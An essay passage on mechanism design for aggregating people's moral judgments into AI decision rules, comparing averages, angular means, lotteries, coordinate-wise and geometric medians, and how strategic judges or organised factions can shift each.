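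The last step doesn't follow, because a group acting together may be able to get a result that no member can get alone. Suppose there are 1,000 judges, 300 of them in the minority, and the two groups' true vectors are 160 degrees apart. All 300 pull the average to one side, and the majority cancels them out. If the whole minority pulled to the other side instead, the average would be 149 degrees from the minority's true vector rather than 160, which is why the two-player game between coordinated groups has no equilibrium. But a minority judge who switches alone moves the average a fraction of a degree farther from that vector. Uncoordinated judges therefore have no reason to switch, and their game does have an equilibrium.

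The claim does hold for the main result. When the outcome is the one the majority wants, no majority judge has a reason to change it, and each minority judge is already moving it as far toward their own preference as one judge can. The outcome is therefore stable even without collusion.

Getting there is harder. Suppose the groups' true vectors are at right angles, everyone has reported honestly, and the average is 23 degrees from the majority's vector. A majority judge acting alone should pull the average back as far as possible by reporting a vector at right angles to it. If all 700 majority judges do this at once, the average ends up 51 degrees from their true vector on the other side. To avoid this, they need to agree on a much smaller tilt or adjust gradually while watching the average. A one-off survey allows neither, but a website that shows people the average after each session, as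 the Moral Machine did, at least allows gradual adjustment.

### Mixed, sincere and poorly informed judges

Feffer and colleagues defend uniform groups as a simplification and say that the problems don't disappear when views vary within a group. But the majority's complete control of the result does depend on uniformity. Suppose no view has a majority, with 35% of judges' vectors at 0 degrees, 35% at 40 and 30% at 150. If each judge acts separately and exaggerates as much as needed to bring the average toward their own view, the average settles at 40 degrees. The exaggerations from the two sides nearly cancel, and the judges at 40 correct the small remainder. The judges in the middle get the result they want, much as they would under a median. In the two-group game, the middle judge always belongs to the majority, so the average matches the majority's view.

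Strategic judges also need to know what everybody else reports, because the best lie depends on it. A minority that guesses wrong can pull the average too far or not far enough. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether language models vote strategically when they can see all the other ballots, and notes that real voters rarely can. Most Moral Machine visitors probably answered sincerely. An organised minority facing a sincere majority is therefore a more realistic worry than two perfectly informed groups, and in that case the majority loses out.

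How much it could lose depends on how far apart real judges are. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, compared vectors fitted to three sets of moral judgments:

| Data | Judges | Average angle between two judges | Largest angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 21° | 54° |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 57° | 147° |
| Food donations | 19 | 62° | 110° |

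At the angles between preference vectors in the Moral Machine data, honest averaging is only slightly unfair. Even if the groups were 54 degrees apart, a 30% minority would win almost 29% of disputes. In simulated symmetric cases, the Moral Machine judge who agreed least with the average still agreed with it about 81% of the time, compared with about 33% in the kidney data. But lying is also more effective when groups are similar. If two uniform groups were 21 degrees apart, an organised minority of just over 26% could win every dispute against an honest majority by lying.

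These angles are not firmly established. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also fitted vectors to Moral Machine, kidney and food-donation data. They found nearly the opposite pattern, with judges disagreeing about direction in the Moral Machine data and mostly about strength of preference in the other two. The angles evidently depend a good deal on how researchers select the judges and fit the vectors.

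Unlike the game, the real method doesn't scale the fitted vectors to length 1. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the plain average because, for every outcome, it gives the score closest to the mean of all the judges' scores, and longer vectors count for more in that mean. Since consistent answers produce longer vectors, a minority that answers consistently can outweigh a majority that doesn't. If a 30% minority's vectors are 2.4 times as long as the majority's, its total weight is 0.72 against 0.70. It then takes over the majority's role in the game and can always get its way. With about 14 answers to fit 23 weights, some set of weights will often match all of a judge's answers, and scaling those weights up then always improves the fit. Unless the designer adds a penalty for large weights, their size depends on where the fitting program stops. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging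 would remove this source of influence.

Judges who can only click on dilemmas, however, have less control over their reported vectors than judges in the game. To report a false vector, a judge has to answer each dilemma as someone with that vector would, and 14 answers determine its direction only roughly. Noothigattu and colleagues mention later work that improves accuracy by assuming that all the judges' vectors come from a common distribution. That assumption should also pull unusual reports towards the rest, including sincere ones.

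Real dilemmas aren't symmetric either. If most of them depend on age or on the number of victims, the angle between two vectors no longer measures how often judges agree, and the percentages above change. The majority can still cancel the minority's report by making the average equal to the majority's own true vector.

### Proportional rules without a lottery

Baharav and colleagues propose replacing the plain average with an angular mean, the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the judges' vectors. With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, the angular mean lies exactly 30% of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, so an honest minority wins 30% of disputes unless the two vectors are directly opposed. For any number of groups, they prove that each group agrees with the rule on at least its own share of all cases, if cases are symmetric. This guarantee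 is weaker than a share of the disputed cases, because it also counts the many cases nobody disputes. The plain average can fail to meet even the weaker guarantee, and a directly opposed minority wins no disputes under it.

In the original data, the plain average and the angular mean differ by only 0.03 degrees on the Moral Machine vectors and by little more than one degree on the other two data sets. To test what happens when people disagree more, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features in each data set that separated the judges most. Under the plain average, the worst-served judge then got 0.3 times their proportional share in the kidney data and 0.4 times in the Moral Machine data. The angular mean gave every judge at least 1.9 times their proportional share in all three data sets.

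The angular mean is fairer to honest minorities but easier to manipulate. A 30% minority that reports almost the opposite of an honest majority's vector moves the angular mean by almost 54 degrees, about twice the most it can move the plain average.

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) replace the single fixed vector with a vote on every decision, cast by each judge's model. The voting rule takes into account who has won before, so a group with 20% of the votes that always agrees should get its way about a fifth of the time. They trained one model per country on Moral Machine answers and let the models vote. When the models didn't already agree closely, the benefits were spread much more evenly than under one global model. One drawback is that a verdict can depend on earlier, unrelated crashes. Another is that a strategic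 judge can gain influence over later decisions by pretending to oppose an option that will win anyway, because the rule then counts that judge as less satisfied.

### Choosing a judge by lot

Under random dictatorship, the designer would adopt the vector of a single judge chosen at random. Feffer and colleagues point out that this solves both problems they found with averaging, because no judge gains by lying and a 30% minority wins with probability 30%, whatever the angle between the groups' vectors.

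Other research suggests that proportional voice and honesty are hard to combine in any other way. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) recalls Allan Gibbard's 1977 result. If voters rank all the options without ties, random dictatorships are the only lotteries that are strategyproof and never choose an option that everyone likes less than another. The paper then shows that no extension of random dictatorship to voters who are indifferent between some options is both strategyproof and efficient, which matters for judges who refuse to rank one life above another. On a single scale, *Random Rank* (2022) finds that a similar lottery is the only strategyproof rule that meets a standard of proportional fairness stricter than the one evenly spaced phantoms satisfy.

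Wojtowicz and colleagues show that other rules are strategyproof in the more restricted case where judges have preference vectors. For example, a majority vote on each dilemma, using the judges' reported vectors, is strategyproof if judges care about the sum of their results over all dilemmas. But a majority with identical preferences then wins every disputed case, so judges have no incentive to misreport, but minorities lose their proportional influence.

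The objections to the lottery are mostly moral. Gibbard himself called such rules unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person picked. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle major social decisions. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues note that people may trust a coworker's judgment more than a stranger's, so a random choice can seem procedurally unfair even when everyone has the same chance of being picked. Feffer and colleagues take these objections seriously for self-driving cars and suggest combining voting with discussion rather than relying only on a better formula.

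The problem with randomness depends on when the designer draws lots. With a single draw, a 30% minority has a 30% chance of setting the rule for every car and a 70% chance of having no influence on it. Drawing a new judge for each crash gives the minority its share over time, but two identical crashes can then end differently, and it would be hard to explain to a victim's family that another draw would have saved the victim. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a designer can build the lottery into a single model whose partly random answers give every judge the same expected benefit, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes. The designer then doesn't have to store a model of each judge, but the verdicts are still random.

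A lottery also ignores how much people care. Suppose nine judges each gain one point from option X and a tenth loses 20. Option Y is better by 11 points in total, but the lottery chooses X nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases has no upper limit relative to the best achievable total. The loss was limited in their four data sets (kidneys, food donations, the Moral Machine and language-model answers) because small groups with very strong views didn't face large groups with weak opposing views.

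*Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) tries to make the choice of dictator more acceptable by letting the voters generate it. Each voter submits a whole number along with a vote, and the remainder after dividing the sum of these numbers by the number of voters identifies the dictator. The rule has an equilibrium in which everyone votes honestly and at least two voters choose their numbers at random. But it isn't strategyproof, because a voter who learns the other numbers can choose a number that makes them the dictator.

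A lottery also has a practical drawback for the Moral Machine. Averaging over a million judges cancels many individual errors, whereas a lottery would make every car follow one judge's vector, estimated from about 14 clicks. A designer who wanted a single draw could pick the judge first and then question them at length. The judge would still have every reason to answer honestly, and the fitted vector would be much closer to what they believe. In the food-donation project, many judges answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted about 90% of their choices.

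## Medians over several moral dimensions

A designer who dislikes both averages and lotteries could take the median of the judges' preference vectors. Vectors have no order from lowest to highest, so their median can't be defined as the middle one. But on a single scale, the median is also the point with the smallest total distance to the reports, and that definition works for vectors once the designer decides how to measure distance.

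One way to measure distance is to add up the gaps on each dimension, as on a street grid. This gives the coordinate-wise median, which is an ordinary median taken on each dimension separately. Using straight-line distance instead gives the geometric median.

Suppose three judges decide how many points lying and cruelty should each add to an act's wrongness, and they report (0, 0), (10, 20) and (20, 10). The coordinate-wise median is (10, 10), and the geometric median is about (12.1, 12.1).

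### A separate median for each dimension

Under the coordinate-wise median, a judge's number for lying affects only the result for lying. The interval argument for a single scale therefore applies to each dimension separately, and an honest report brings the result on every dimension as close to the judge's view as the judge can get it. Honest reporting is therefore best for any judge with separable preferences, meaning that the judge always prefers a closer result on one dimension, whatever happens on the others. Such a judge may still care far more about cruelty than about lying.

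Some moral views aren't separable. Suppose a judge thinks a car should give a weight of 60 to the ages of both passengers and pedestrians, but cares mostly that the two weights are equal. The other two judges both report 20 for passengers, but report 20 and 80 for pedestrians. If the first judge reports honestly, the medians are 20 for passengers and 60 for pedestrians. If the judge falsely reports 20 for pedestrians, both medians are 20, which gives the judge the equal weights they wanted.

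The coordinate-wise median can also produce a vector that suits nobody. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three voters report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If these are moral weights, each judge thinks a different consideration is the only one that matters, but the median is (0, 0, 0), a rule that ranks all options equally. The geometric median puts a third of the weight on each consideration, which is closer to all three judges' views.

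Minorities also do badly. If more than half of the judges share one vector, the median on every dimension matches that vector. Feffer and colleagues point out that this is arguably worse than averaging, because the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The geometric median has the same defect.

### Who chooses the dimensions

The designer in the first example could instead have judges vote on the total of the lying and cruelty weights and on the difference between them. The same honest opinions give totals of 0, 30 and 30, with median 30, and differences of 0, −10 and 10, with median 0. Both weights are now 15 instead of 10, although no judge has changed their opinion.

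Legislatures also choose which axes to vote on. In 1974 the US Congress stopped deciding appropriations one at a time and began voting on overall spending first. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, treat such changes as rotations of the axes. A rotation doesn't change the mean, but it can move the coordinate-wise median. They look for rotations that make voters better off, and note that an agenda setter could choose a rotation that serves their own interests.

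Gershkov and colleagues measure dissatisfaction by squared distance, so the mean would be ideal if people reported honestly. Majority voting on any fixed set of issues achieves at least 50% of the best possible efficiency. Voting on the total and the difference of two issues raises the guarantee to at least 88% in a very large electorate whose ideal points on the two issues are independent draws from the same log-concave distribution (a class that includes the bell curve). The vote on the difference loses no efficiency because the differences are spread evenly around zero, which makes their median equal to their mean.

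But for moral weights, such a rotation can bring back the incentive to misreport. Suppose a judge wants 50 points each for cruelty and lying, but cares only about the cruelty weight. Of the other two judges, one wants 40 for cruelty and 20 for lying, and the other wants 90 for cruelty and 50 for lying.

| The judge's report (cruelty, lying) | Median total | Median difference | Resulting weights (cruelty, lying) |
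| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: (50, 50) | 100 | 20 | (60, 40) |
| False: (40, 40) | 80 | 20 | (50, 30) |

By lying, this judge gets exactly the weight they want for cruelty. If the panel had voted on cruelty directly, an honest report would have gotten them the same weight. So the safest dimensions to vote on are the ones that judges care about separately, and a designer has to find out what those are.

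Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, shows how little room there is to avoid the choice. Jia considers rules without randomness that are strategyproof for judges who care about straight-line distance. The rules must also meet four conditions:

- they treat all judges alike;
- they adopt any vector on which everyone agrees;
- when all reports shift by the same amount, the result shifts with them;
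- no single judge can send the result arbitrarily far while the other reports stay fixed.

In any number of dimensions, every such rule uses one fixed set of perpendicular axes and, on each axis, picks the report at a fixed rank, such as the median or the third lowest. The designer therefore can't let the reports determine the axes without giving up one of these properties. Earlier researchers had proved similar results for two dimensions.

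The designer has to choose which features to measure as well as which axes to use. If the survey never mentions whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, no median can recover what judges think about it.

### Trading votes

The median's protection against coalitions doesn't extend to panels that vote on several questions. Suppose three judges vote on whether a car should consider people's age, their criminal record and whether they were crossing legally. Each judge wants a yes on a different question, which is worth 5 points to that judge, and a no on the other two, worth 1 point each.

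If everyone is honest, every feature fails by two votes to one, and each judge gets 2 points for the two refusals it wanted. If judges 1 and 2 instead agree to support each other's features, both features pass. Judges 1 and 2 then each get 5 points for their own feature and 1 for the refusal of the third, while judge 3 gets nothing.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone is honest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
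| Judges 1 and 2 trade votes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Judge 1 breaks the deal, judge 2 keeps it | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| All three say yes to everything | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Whether the trade is bad depends on the designer's aim. The trade doubles total satisfaction from 6 to 12 points, because it lets the two judges express how strongly they feel. But the car now uses two features that most of the panel believes it should ignore, so the votes are worse evidence of the right standard.

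A different way of counting votes won't prevent such trades without creating other problems. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) study voters who choose a subset of a list of objects. They prove that if voters have separable preferences and any subset can be chosen, the only rules that individuals can't manipulate decide each object separately, according to which groups of voters support it. Majority voting on each feature is one of these rules.

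The two traders do have a reason to cheat each other. If judge 1 secretly votes no on judge 2's feature while judge 2 keeps the promise, judge 1 gets 7 points and judge 2 gets 1. Judge 2 has the same incentive, and if both cheat, they are back to 2 points each. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, prove that honest voting is "coalition-proof" under all coordinate-wise medians, including those with fixed votes. This means that no agreement benefits all its members unless some of them would profit from breaking it.

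A similar example from Peleg and Sudhölter shows the limit of the guarantee. If all three judges say yes to everything, each gets 5 points. Because every question passes unanimously, no judge can change a result alone, but two can together. If judges 1 and 2 return to honest voting while judge 3 still says yes to everything, judges 1 and 2 get 6 points each.

This stability depends on judges being unable to enforce their promises. A secret ballot makes enforcement harder, but an association that fills in its members' surveys, or one person with several accounts, controls multiple reports directly.

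### The geometric median as a balance of pulls

The geometric median of reports r₁, …, rₙ is the point *z* that minimises

‖z − r₁‖ + … + ‖z − rₙ‖

where ‖ ‖ means straight-line distance. Imagine that every judge pulls the result towards their own report with the same force, however far away the report is. The geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel out. Under the mean, by contrast, a judge's pull grows with distance. Under the geometric median, a judge who moves a report further out along the same line from the result changes nothing.

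The geometric median depends on straight-line distances, which don't change when the axes are rotated, so it doesn't matter whether the designer asks about lying and cruelty or about their total and difference. But the units do matter, because if the designer stretches the cruelty scale, the judges' pulls change direction and may no longer balance. The coordinate-wise median has the opposite weakness, since stretching a single scale doesn't change which point it picks, but mixing two scales can. The geometric median is also always a weighted average of the reports, because from any point outside the group, all the judges would pull back towards it.

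No minority can move the geometric median wherever it likes. Far from the honest judges, all their pulls point in nearly the same direction, and a smaller group can't balance them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let *h* be the number of honest judges, *s* the smaller number of strategic ones, and *D* the greatest distance between any honest report and the geometric median of the honest reports. Then the strategic judges can't move the result further from that median than

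D / √(1 − (s/h)²)

With 30 strategic judges out of 100, the limit is 1.11 times *D*, and with 45 it is 1.74 times *D*. Because of this robustness, machine-learning engineers use the geometric median to defend against poisoning, which a later section covers.

The geometric median minimises total distance, so it is also a benchmark for the accuracy of strategyproof rules. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, show that in two dimensions, with an odd number *n* of judges, the coordinate-wise median's total distance is at most √2·√(n² + 1)/(n + 1) times the minimum. This bound is 1.12 for three judges and approaches 1.41 for large panels. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, prove that the ratio stays below 1.55 in any number of dimensions. Researchers had expected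 it to grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, which would be almost 5 for the 23 features of the Moral Machine model.

Jia's later paper adds that, for three or more judges, no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats judges alike has a better worst case. Treating judges unequally can help a little in small panels. With four judges and at least three dimensions, counting one judge's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41, but this advantage vanishes as the panel grows.

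Choosing the direction of the axes at random, independently of the reports, can also help. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, studies this method and cites a result by Barak that it lowers the worst-case ratio in two dimensions from 1.41 to 4/π, or about 1.27. Judges who care about straight-line distance still can't gain by lying on their own. But random axes mix the features together, so the judge who cares only about cruelty can exploit them, just as with the total and the difference.

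### How much one judge can gain

The geometric median isn't strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with three voters, one of them extremely far from the others. Suppose the judges are setting weights for legality and age. The first reports (0, 0), the second honestly reports (0, 52), and the third reports a huge weight for legality and 0 for age. Each report pulls on the median with equal force, and the three pulls balance only when they are 120 degrees apart. This puts the median at about (15, 26), which is 30 away from the second judge's view.

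The third judge's pull is always towards more legality, so the direction of the first judge's pull is fixed too. The second judge can therefore only move the result along a line through (0, 0). The point on that line closest to (0, 52) is (22.5, 39), at a distance of 26, and the second judge reaches it by reporting (0, 78). This gives the second judge a worse result on legality but a better one on age than honest reporting would. An honest report would leave the result 2/√3 times as far from (0, 52), or about 15% farther.

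Other arrangements allow much more, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on this ratio holds for all sets of reports. Their proof puts equal numbers of judges at (−X, −1), (−X, 1), (X, −1) and (X, 1), where *X* is large, so the panel is deeply split on the first dimension and almost united on the second. Moving the result slightly along the first dimension hardly changes the directions of the pulls, so it meets little resistance. Moving it slightly along the second turns all the pulls and meets X² times as much resistance.

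A single extra judge can therefore choose any result within a thin ellipse that is longest along the split. For a judge in the worst position just outside the ellipse, the honest result can be far from the point of the ellipse closest to the judge. With *X* = 8 and a very large panel, an honest report leaves the result about 4 times as far from what this judge wants as the best strategic report would, and this factor grows without limit as *X* grows.

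This effect is small in absolute terms, because the honest miss in the proof is only 1/(n√n), where *n* is the number of other judges. With 10,000 of them, the judge is quadrupling a distance of less than a millionth of a point, on a scale where the two camps are 16 points apart. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that only voters with very precisely placed views gain a lot, so strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. A group of judges with the same view can gain more. The researchers simulated half a million reports, giving strategic voters 1% of the voting power and a shared target chosen to be vulnerable. The possible gain rose as the honest reports became more stretched in one direction.

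A more reassuring theorem applies to large panels. Suppose the other judges' reports are drawn independently from one smooth distribution with at least five dimensions. Let Λ be the ratio between the result's strongest and weakest resistance to being moved, across all directions. If the panel is large enough, then with high probability no judge can gain more than a limit that depends on how uneven the resistance is. The limit is practically zero when resistance is the same in all directions. Otherwise it lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1, which for Λ = 4 means between 25% and 300%. The theorem does not cover factions or judges who adjust to one another, because their reports are not independent.

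The limit gets worse if judges care most about the dimension that divides them. Suppose resistance is 25 times as strong across the split as along it. For a judge who cares equally about both dimensions, the honest miss can be 2.6 times the strategic one under the formula. If the judge cares five times as much about errors on the divisive dimension, the factor rises to 12.5.

To address this, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a skewed geometric median. The designer rescales the dimensions, finds the geometric median and then reverses the scaling. The right scaling weakens judges' pull along the divisive dimension and strengthens it along the others. For the judge who cares five times as much about the divisive dimension, the incentive to lie disappears in a large panel if the median resists movement along that dimension 25 times as strongly as along the other. But a scaling that suits this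 judge will not suit someone with other priorities. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also leave open whether a suitable scaling always exists and how to compute it.

### Drift towards the most divisive question

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that strategic voting can create a vicious cycle. A strategic voter does best by reporting a position closer to the line along which the others already disagree. If everyone does this, the reports cluster more tightly around that line, which strengthens the incentive to move towards it, until voters in effect ignore every dimension but the most polarised one.

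The first step of the argument is sound. Each judge has one unit of pull, which moves the result furthest where resistance is weakest. If a judge's view is far from the result by the same distance on both dimensions, and the second dimension resists four times as strongly as the first, the most useful pull puts four times as much weight on the first.

A simple calculation suggests that the cycle can also continue. Suppose four equal groups want results 5 points to either side of the centre on one dimension and 4 points to either side on another, in all four combinations. Nobody has much influence alone, everyone keeps their report equally far from the centre, and in each round they choose the best direction given the last round's reports. At first, the reports differ 0.8 times as much on the second dimension as on the first. This ratio falls to 0.51 after one round, 0.21 after two and 0.04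 after three, so a slight difference in how divisive the two questions are almost removes one of them from the reports.

However, the result stays at the centre throughout because the groups balance, so drift in the reports needn't make the learned rule wrong. The greater danger is that the neglected dimension becomes hard to correct. Suppose judges disagree strongly about whether a car should favour the young and mildly about how much legality should count. Once they all use their influence on age, the weight for legality stays roughly where it was, and the flattened reports make it hard for any single judge to change. A designer reading the reports would also conclude that the public disagrees only about age, and might drop legality from the next survey.

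Strategic reports can exaggerate disagreement under other rules too. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, model people who state an opinion on several online and offline channels and a platform that averages what they say. People lose utility by lying, but in equilibrium everyone overstates their distance from the consensus, so the platform observes more polarisation than there is. The model covers only one question, so it supports the point about exaggeration but not the collapse of several questions into one.

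Such a collapse is not always a distortion. *Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray, 2019) analyses elections in which voters share a common interest but policy has many dimensions. In that model, the only stable outcome bundles logically related issues together efficiently, which could explain why politics so often reduces to left against right. If judges' views on age and legality both follow from one deeper principle, reports that fall on a single line may be accurate.

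The vicious cycle, like the equilibria under least squares, requires judges to know a lot about one another's reports. It is therefore more plausible on a platform where organised groups vote repeatedly than in a one-off survey. The coordinate-wise median doesn't create this particular temptation, because a judge who exaggerates about age loses no influence over legality.

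## How far a faction can move a majority or median rule

Under the median on a single scale, a coalition can't gain by lying instead of reporting its members' own views, but it can still move the median. The proof that lying doesn't help doesn't cover people who report something unrelated to their views, or people who would never have joined the panel without an organiser.

Suppose 80 judges grade an act and their honest grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the median is 50. Twenty more people join and all report 100, which raises the median to about 62.5. If the twenty believe the act deserves 80, they gain nothing by exaggerating, since twenty reports of 80 would have had the same effect. But if they believe it deserves 30 and somebody has paid them to report 100, their lie raises the median by 25 points, because their honest reports would have lowered it to about 37.5.

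The twenty may instead sincerely believe 100 is the right answer, but have joined the panel only because an association sent them the link. Every report is then honest and no incentive guarantee has failed, but the panel no longer represents the public it came from.

### The shift in the median

Let *f* be the faction's share of all reports, and suppose every member reports the top of the scale. Half of all reports must lie below the median, and all of these come from honest judges, who make up only 1 − *f* of the panel. The median therefore lands at the honest judges' quantile

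0.5 / (1 − f)

A 20% faction reporting the top of the scale moves the median to the 62.5th percentile of honest opinion (0.5/0.8), and one reporting the bottom moves it to the 37.5th. The last column below shows the shift if honest grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Faction's share of reports | Honest percentile that becomes the median | Shift in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
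| 5% | 52.6 | 1 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 2 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 5 |
| 30% | 71.4 | 8 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 15 |
| 49% | 98.0 | 31 |

Bribing existing judges is more effective than adding new ones, because each bribe also removes an honest report from the other side. If a fifth of the panel, all of whom would have reported grades below the median, report 100 instead, the median moves to the 70th percentile of the panel's true grades.

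The formula limits how many honest judges the median can pass, but it doesn't limit how many points the median can move. Dietrich and List cite Galton's case of some 800 visitors to a fair who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. They note that a few guesses of zero or a million pounds would have made no difference. But moral grades often leave a gap in the middle. If 45 of the 80 honest judges report 10 and 35 report 90, the median is 10, and adding twenty recruits who report 100 raises it to 90.

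Recruiting more honest judges helps only if it reduces the faction's share. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the standard result for honest reports that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. As long as *f* is below a fifth, the median's squared error is at most a constant times

σ² × (1/n + f²)

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of reports *n* grows. The second term comes from the faction and doesn't depend on *n*. With a 10% faction, the two terms are equal at 100 judges, and at 10,000 judges the faction's term is 100 times as large as the sampling term.

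### When a majority flips

For a yes/no question, let *p* be the share of honest judges on the winning side. If the whole faction votes the other way, the winning side keeps *p*(1 − *f*) of all votes and loses once this falls below half, which happens when

f > 1 − 1/(2p)

| Honest split | Recruits needed for a tie, per 100 honest judges | Recruits as a share of all votes | Majority judges who must switch for a tie, per 100 |
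| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90–10 | 80 | 44% | 40 |
| 75–25 | 50 | 33% | 25 |
| 60–40 | 20 | 17% | 10 |
| 52–48 | 4 | 4% | 2 |

One more vote than these numbers reverses the verdict. The table treats each question separately, so it leaves out what a faction could gain by trading votes.

Requiring a supermajority makes it harder for a faction to force a verdict but easier to block one. Suppose the rule condemns an act only if two thirds of the panel vote "wrong". When honest judges are evenly split, a faction needs a third of all votes to force a condemnation, whereas almost any faction could do so under simple majority. But when 80% of honest judges think the act is wrong, a faction needs only 17% of the votes to block the verdict, compared with 37.5% under simple majority. In general, if a verdict requires a share *s* of all votes and a share *p* of honest judges support it, a faction can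 block it once the faction's share of the votes exceeds 1 − *s*/*p*. A designer who requires a supermajority for condemnation should therefore expect attacks from factions that want acquittals.

### What a 50% breakdown point leaves out

Statisticians usually describe the median's robustness by its breakdown point, which is 50%. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines maximum bias as the furthest that a given share of corrupted data can move an estimate, and the breakdown point as the smallest share that makes the maximum bias infinite. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because a single report can move it any distance if it is extreme enough.

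This guarantee is useful for measurements on an unlimited scale, where a broken sensor might report a billion degrees. It is much less useful for a moral grade between 0 and 100, since no error can exceed 100 points and a shift of 20 may already change how a system treats people.

For a majority vote, the flipping formula gives a threshold of 50% only when *p* is 1, meaning that the honest judges are unanimous. Designers mostly convene panels for questions on which honest people disagree, and there the threshold can be 17% or 4%. Dietrich and List defend the median as the only grade that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. That is a good reason to prefer it, but on a divided panel a few reports can change which grade is the median.

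### Limiting the shift with fixed votes

The median with evenly spaced phantoms, the proportional rule described earlier, has a better worst case. On a scale from 0 to 1, a faction that controls a share *f* of the reports can move the result by at most *f*.

In a large panel, this rule picks the point *x* at which the share of judges reporting more than *x* equals *x*. Suppose a share *f* of the judges change their reports and the result rises to *y*. Before the change, at most a share *x* of the judges reported more than *y*, because *y* is above *x*. The change adds at most *f* to that share, and the new result must equal the new share, so *y* is at most *x* + *f*. By the same argument, the result can fall by at most *f*.

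In the earlier example of 60 judges at 0 and 40 at 1, the plain median was 0 and the phantom rule gave 0.4. If 25 recruits join and report 1, they make up 20% of the new panel. The median jumps to 1, while the phantom rule's result rises to 0.52.

When honest judges agree, however, the median resists a faction better than the phantom rule does. If all the honest judges report 0, a 20% faction can't move the median, but it can move the phantom rule to 0.2. That is as far as it could move the mean, though the phantom rule, unlike the mean, doesn't reward exaggeration. The plain median is therefore better for a designer who expects near-unanimity and mainly fears a hostile faction. For a public split into two camps, the phantom rule is safer, provided the system can handle an intermediate grade sensibly.

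### Cases that few judges see

In all these formulas, *f* is the faction's share of the reports on one question, which can be far larger than its share of the panel. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies systems with so many items that each voter can score only a few. Some items will have no honest scores, and a single malicious voter can set the median for any of those items to any value.

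Letting judges choose their cases makes this much worse. In a survey where 1,000 judges each grade 20 of 1,000 cases, a faction of 50 makes up 5% of the panel. If its members all pick the same 20 cases, each of those cases gets 50 reports from the faction and, on average, 19 from everyone else. The faction then has 72% of the votes on every case it cares about, and a model fitted to the results will carry the faction's verdicts over to similar cases.

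Assigning cases at random removes most of the problem, because each case then gets about one report from the faction and 19 from honest judges. But this works well only with enough judges per case. If the faction makes up 20% of judges and each case gets three judges, the faction has a majority on about 10% of cases by chance. With 25 judges per case, this falls to about 0.04%. The faction can also change the result without a majority when the honest judges on a case disagree.

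Allouah and colleagues propose limiting each voter's influence directly. They call a method *L*-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes no score by more than *L*, so that *F* malicious voters can move a score by at most *F* × *L*. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition. Their replacement for the median picks the score *z* that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − r₁| + … + |z − rₙ|

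Each judge pulls the score towards their own report with one unit of force, as under the ordinary median. The first term pulls the score back towards zero, more strongly the further the score is from zero. If *L* is 5, a lone judge who reports 90 can raise the score only to 5, and it takes 18 judges reporting 90 to raise it to 90. Where coverage is good, the first term has little effect. For example, with 30 honest reports of 20 and 10 recruits reporting 90, the score is 20, just as under the median.

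Under this rule, a single judge also can't gain by misreporting a case. The spring adds a pull that the judge can't change, so the interval argument for the median still applies.

Limiting each voter's influence keeps cases that few people grade near zero, whatever the truth. If only three people grade an atrocity, and all give it 90, it scores 15. Zero therefore has to be a safe default, and choosing that default is a moral decision. The limit on a faction's influence also depends on its number of voters rather than its share of them, so someone with 20 accounts could still move a case no one else has graded by 100 points. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no resilient method can always recover a view shared by most of the active voters when grades are sparse.

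### Weighting judges by agreement

A designer could also try to identify the bad judges and give their judgments less weight. Without known correct answers to check against, the obvious test is how often a judge agrees with everyone else.

Dropping judges who rarely match the majority works well against careless judges on easy questions. Suppose a survey has 60 yes/no cases and drops anyone who matches the majority on fewer than 40. A person who clicks at random has less than a 1% chance of passing. If honest judges match the majority 80% of the time, almost all of them pass.

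On contested questions, the same test removes many honest judges. If every case splits 60–40 and the judges are otherwise alike, each honest judge matches the majority about 60% of the time, and the test removes about four in five of them. But a faction whose members answer the easy survey honestly, except on five cases that matter to them, will usually pass. If a faction is large enough to set the majority verdict on many cases, the test counts against everyone outside it.

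Weighting by agreement also brings back an incentive to lie that the median had removed, because judges can keep their influence by reporting what they expect the majority to say.

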